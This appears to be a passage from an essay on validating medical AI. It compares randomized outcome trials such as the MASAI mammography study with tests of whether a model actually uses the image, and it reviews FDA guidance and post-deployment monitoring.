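| Radiologist | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Clinicians and the model both miss 10% of the cases, but the model misses five times as many patients who still need treatment. A hospital that judged the model only against the human miss rate would see no difference between them.

To meet this objection, a hospital has to compare the model's errors with its doctors' errors among the patients whose treatment depends on the answer. The model does not have to be perfect. Radiologists may also miss untreated pneumothoraces more often than treated ones, since a chest drain is a clue for them too.

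Both views also require the right human rate for comparison. When a doctor makes the final decision, the relevant comparison is between doctors working alone and doctors working with the model, because the model changes what they notice and believe. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with CORA, while CORA alone scored 87.5%. Their score with CORA could not have been predicted from either of the other two.

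## Whether trials of patient outcomes make checks of input use unnecessary

A randomized trial can compare doctors who work alone with doctors who use a model. If patients do at least as well when doctors use the model, a hospital may reasonably ask why anyone should also test whether the model used the scan.

### The case for judging by outcomes

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

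Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this to be false. Researchers who gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer stopped their trial early because those people developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group. On this view, a measured result is worth more than an explanation, and rejecting an accurate model because it is opaque can lead to avoidable deaths.

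A trial also tests the whole system, including how clinicians respond to the model's advice, which no test of the model alone can measure. If clinicians follow wrong advice or ignore right advice, this affects patients' outcomes and therefore the trial's result.

This is a strong argument against requiring every model to be explainable, but a swap test doesn't require an explanation. It is an experiment, like a trial, so anyone who trusts experiments more than theories has no reason to reject it. The remaining question is whether a good trial makes this smaller experiment unnecessary.

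### The MASAI trial

The best test case is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

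The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
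| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that in earlier analyses of the trial, the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was not appreciably worse, which they defined in advance as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher than the standard rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its goal but did not show a reduction. An article in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists reduced interval cancers as a key takeaway, even though it also quotes the researchers as saying that the study was not powered to show superiority.

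The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 interval cancers appeared with AI and 93 without. Radiologists with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman, but sensitivity counts them all as successes. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

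MASAI provides some evidence that the AI used the mammograms, because a program that ignored them could hardly have helped radiologists find 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The interval-cancer result alone would not be evidence of this, because an AI that chose at random which mammograms got a second reader might also have stayed within the 20% margin if second readers add little.

### What the trial result does not cover

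The women in MASAI had their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022, and the main result appeared in January 2026. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because counting interval cancers takes about two years of follow-up. A developer can release several new versions in that time. In the United States, a manufacturer can have a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A new version can be worse at some tasks, as when Gurram's MedScope-4B lost its ability to detect pneumothorax during further training.

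The comparison with aspirin is weakest on consistency. An aspirin tablet has the same composition wherever a patient takes it, and the manufacturer tests each batch to confirm this. A model's answer, however, depends partly on the scanner, the patients and the software that delivers the image, all of which differ between hospitals and change over time.

A rare fault can easily go unnoticed in a large trial like MASAI. Suppose the software loses one mammogram in 10,000 and the AI scores the blank image as low risk. In the AI group, this would have happened to about five women. Since about 0.8% of the group had cancer, there would have been only about a 4% chance that any of the five had it, so the fault would almost certainly not have changed the trial's result. Over ten million examinations, it would affect 1,000 women, about eight of them with cancer. At least one radiologist read every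 mammogram in MASAI, which would limit the harm, but a system that works without a radiologist lacks that protection. A tester could find the fault in minutes by sending the software an empty file.

A shortcut can also survive a trial because it really helps patients while the trial lasts. Suppose a model decides which chest X-rays a radiologist reads first, and it has learned to recognise X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave the ward. The sickest patients' X-rays move to the front of the queue, so those patients get treatment sooner. The trial succeeds, and someone who judges only by outcomes may see no problem. But the hospital could have had the same benefit from a rule that puts portable X-rays first, and the benefit would disappear at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone at night.

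Some shortcuts would cause a model to fail a trial. If a pneumothorax alert detected only chest drains, it would flag patients whom doctors had already treated, so a trial that measured time to treatment would probably show no benefit. The researchers would know that the alert had failed but not why.

In another case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have put these patients in danger. A trial of that use could have revealed the harm, but only after patients had suffered it. Adding asthma to stored records and recalculating the risk would have shown that asthma lowered the prediction, without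 endangering anyone. Whether that is a fault depends on what the hospital uses the prediction for.

### What each method can detect

| Problem | Trial of patient outcomes | Test of input use |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept the model's wrong answers | Yes, through the effect on patients | No |
| The model finds disease that would never have caused harm | Yes, with long enough follow-up | No |
| The model uses the right evidence but often misreads it | Yes, if the errors affect enough patients | No |
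| The model relies on a shortcut that works at every trial site | No | Yes, if the tester changes that feature |
| The software occasionally loses an image | Only if it happens often enough | Yes, if the test includes the hospital's software |
| A later version ignores evidence that the tested one used | No | Yes, if someone repeats the test |

A model can pass every input test and still be useless. Only a comparison of patients shows whether using the evidence does any good.

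Input tests can also help a trial result stay useful after the model is updated. The researchers could run the tested version on stored images from the trial, with lesions erased or images swapped, and save its answers. When the developer releases a new version, repeating the runs would show whether it still responds to the same evidence, and would take days rather than the years needed for a new trial. Similar responses would not prove that patients will do equally well, but a large difference would be a good reason not to rely on the old trial.

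### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which describes what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. The FDA warns that a model can learn features of a particular scanner or clinic that have little to do with disease. For example, every diseased case in a set of melanoma photographs might include a ruler. The FDA adds that a model's reliance on such features is particularly hard to discover if the test data contain them too.

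The FDA addresses this through its advice on choosing test cases. Manufacturers should keep the test data away from the developers, generally take them from different sites, and describe the equipment that produced the images. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* adds that they should report results separately for each site and type of equipment, and check whether the device's results are repeatable.

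The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues scored much lower within each hospital than on the combined data, and reporting by site would have shown this. But a model can do well at every site, and give repeatable results, without using the evidence in the image.

This draft is not binding, so it does not require any manufacturer to do an image-free run or a swap test. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. It also says that it decides which tests a device needs based on risk, so a reviewer could still ask for such a test in an individual case, and some manufacturers may already have had to do one.

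The FDA has not yet finalized the draft. It aims to do so in the 2027 fiscal year, which began this month, and to draft separate guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, sets out early ideas and is neither final nor draft guidance. It proposes testing devices somewhat the way medicine tests doctors, first on benchmarks and then under realistic conditions. The second stage need not be a trial. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options, which range from rerunning past cases to a randomized trial.

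A good time for input tests would be during shadow deployment, when the device runs on current patients but no clinician sees its answers. A tester could then withhold or swap images in the hospital's own system without affecting anyone's care.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, lists ten areas for the benchmarks, including repeated runs, reworded questions, false confidence and performance in different groups of patients. As Innolitics describes them, none involves removing or swapping the image. The FDA paper may still include such a test, since a summary can omit details. Its omission would matter because a model such as LLaVA-Rad can do well on reworded questions while making little use of the image.

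Reporting guidelines list what researchers should describe in a paper. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of prediction models, STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. They don't determine which products a hospital may use. An item on running the model without images could make it obvious when researchers had not done so, but it could not by itself make a manufacturer run that test before selling a product.

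### Monitoring after deployment

A model stays in use after its trial ends, so the FDA recommends that manufacturers keep measuring its performance. This is voluntary for many devices. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA typically does not require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, which is open to devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It may require a plan for devices that take the De Novo route (for new types of device) or need full premarket approval. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes plans that would track changes in performance and possible causes, such as shifts in the input data.

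The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before it goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict and costs manufacturers less. The firm works for those manufacturers, but its point about unpredictable failures applies to lost images and new versions. However, patients bear the risk until monitoring detects the problem. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, and commenters disagree about the best approach.

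The protection the trade would offer depends on what the monitoring measures. The discussion paper mentions three methods: independent clinicians review a sample of answers, software checks for drift (gradual changes in the data or the results), and the manufacturer repeats the original benchmarks.

Reviewing a sample is a slow way to find rare faults. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reports a month, one in 1,000 of them without receiving the image, and clinicians review 1%. The 100 reports they review have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten affected reports. Reviewers might not recognise an affected report if they saw one, because a report that invents normal findings is correct whenever the X-ray is normal. They would need to see the file the model received, not just the scan in the hospital's archive.

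Drift monitoring can miss the same fault if it tracks only the answers. A model that invents findings for missing images may report pneumonia about as often as before. Tracking the inputs, for example by counting blank or missing files, would reveal the fault directly.

Repeating the benchmarks works best when a model changes, including when another company updates a model that a device depends on. But if the manufacturer sends the test images straight to the model, the benchmark cannot detect a fault in a hospital's software. A model can also score better while using its input less, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on PMC-VQA after further training. The manufacturer would notice this only if it also repeated the benchmark without the images.
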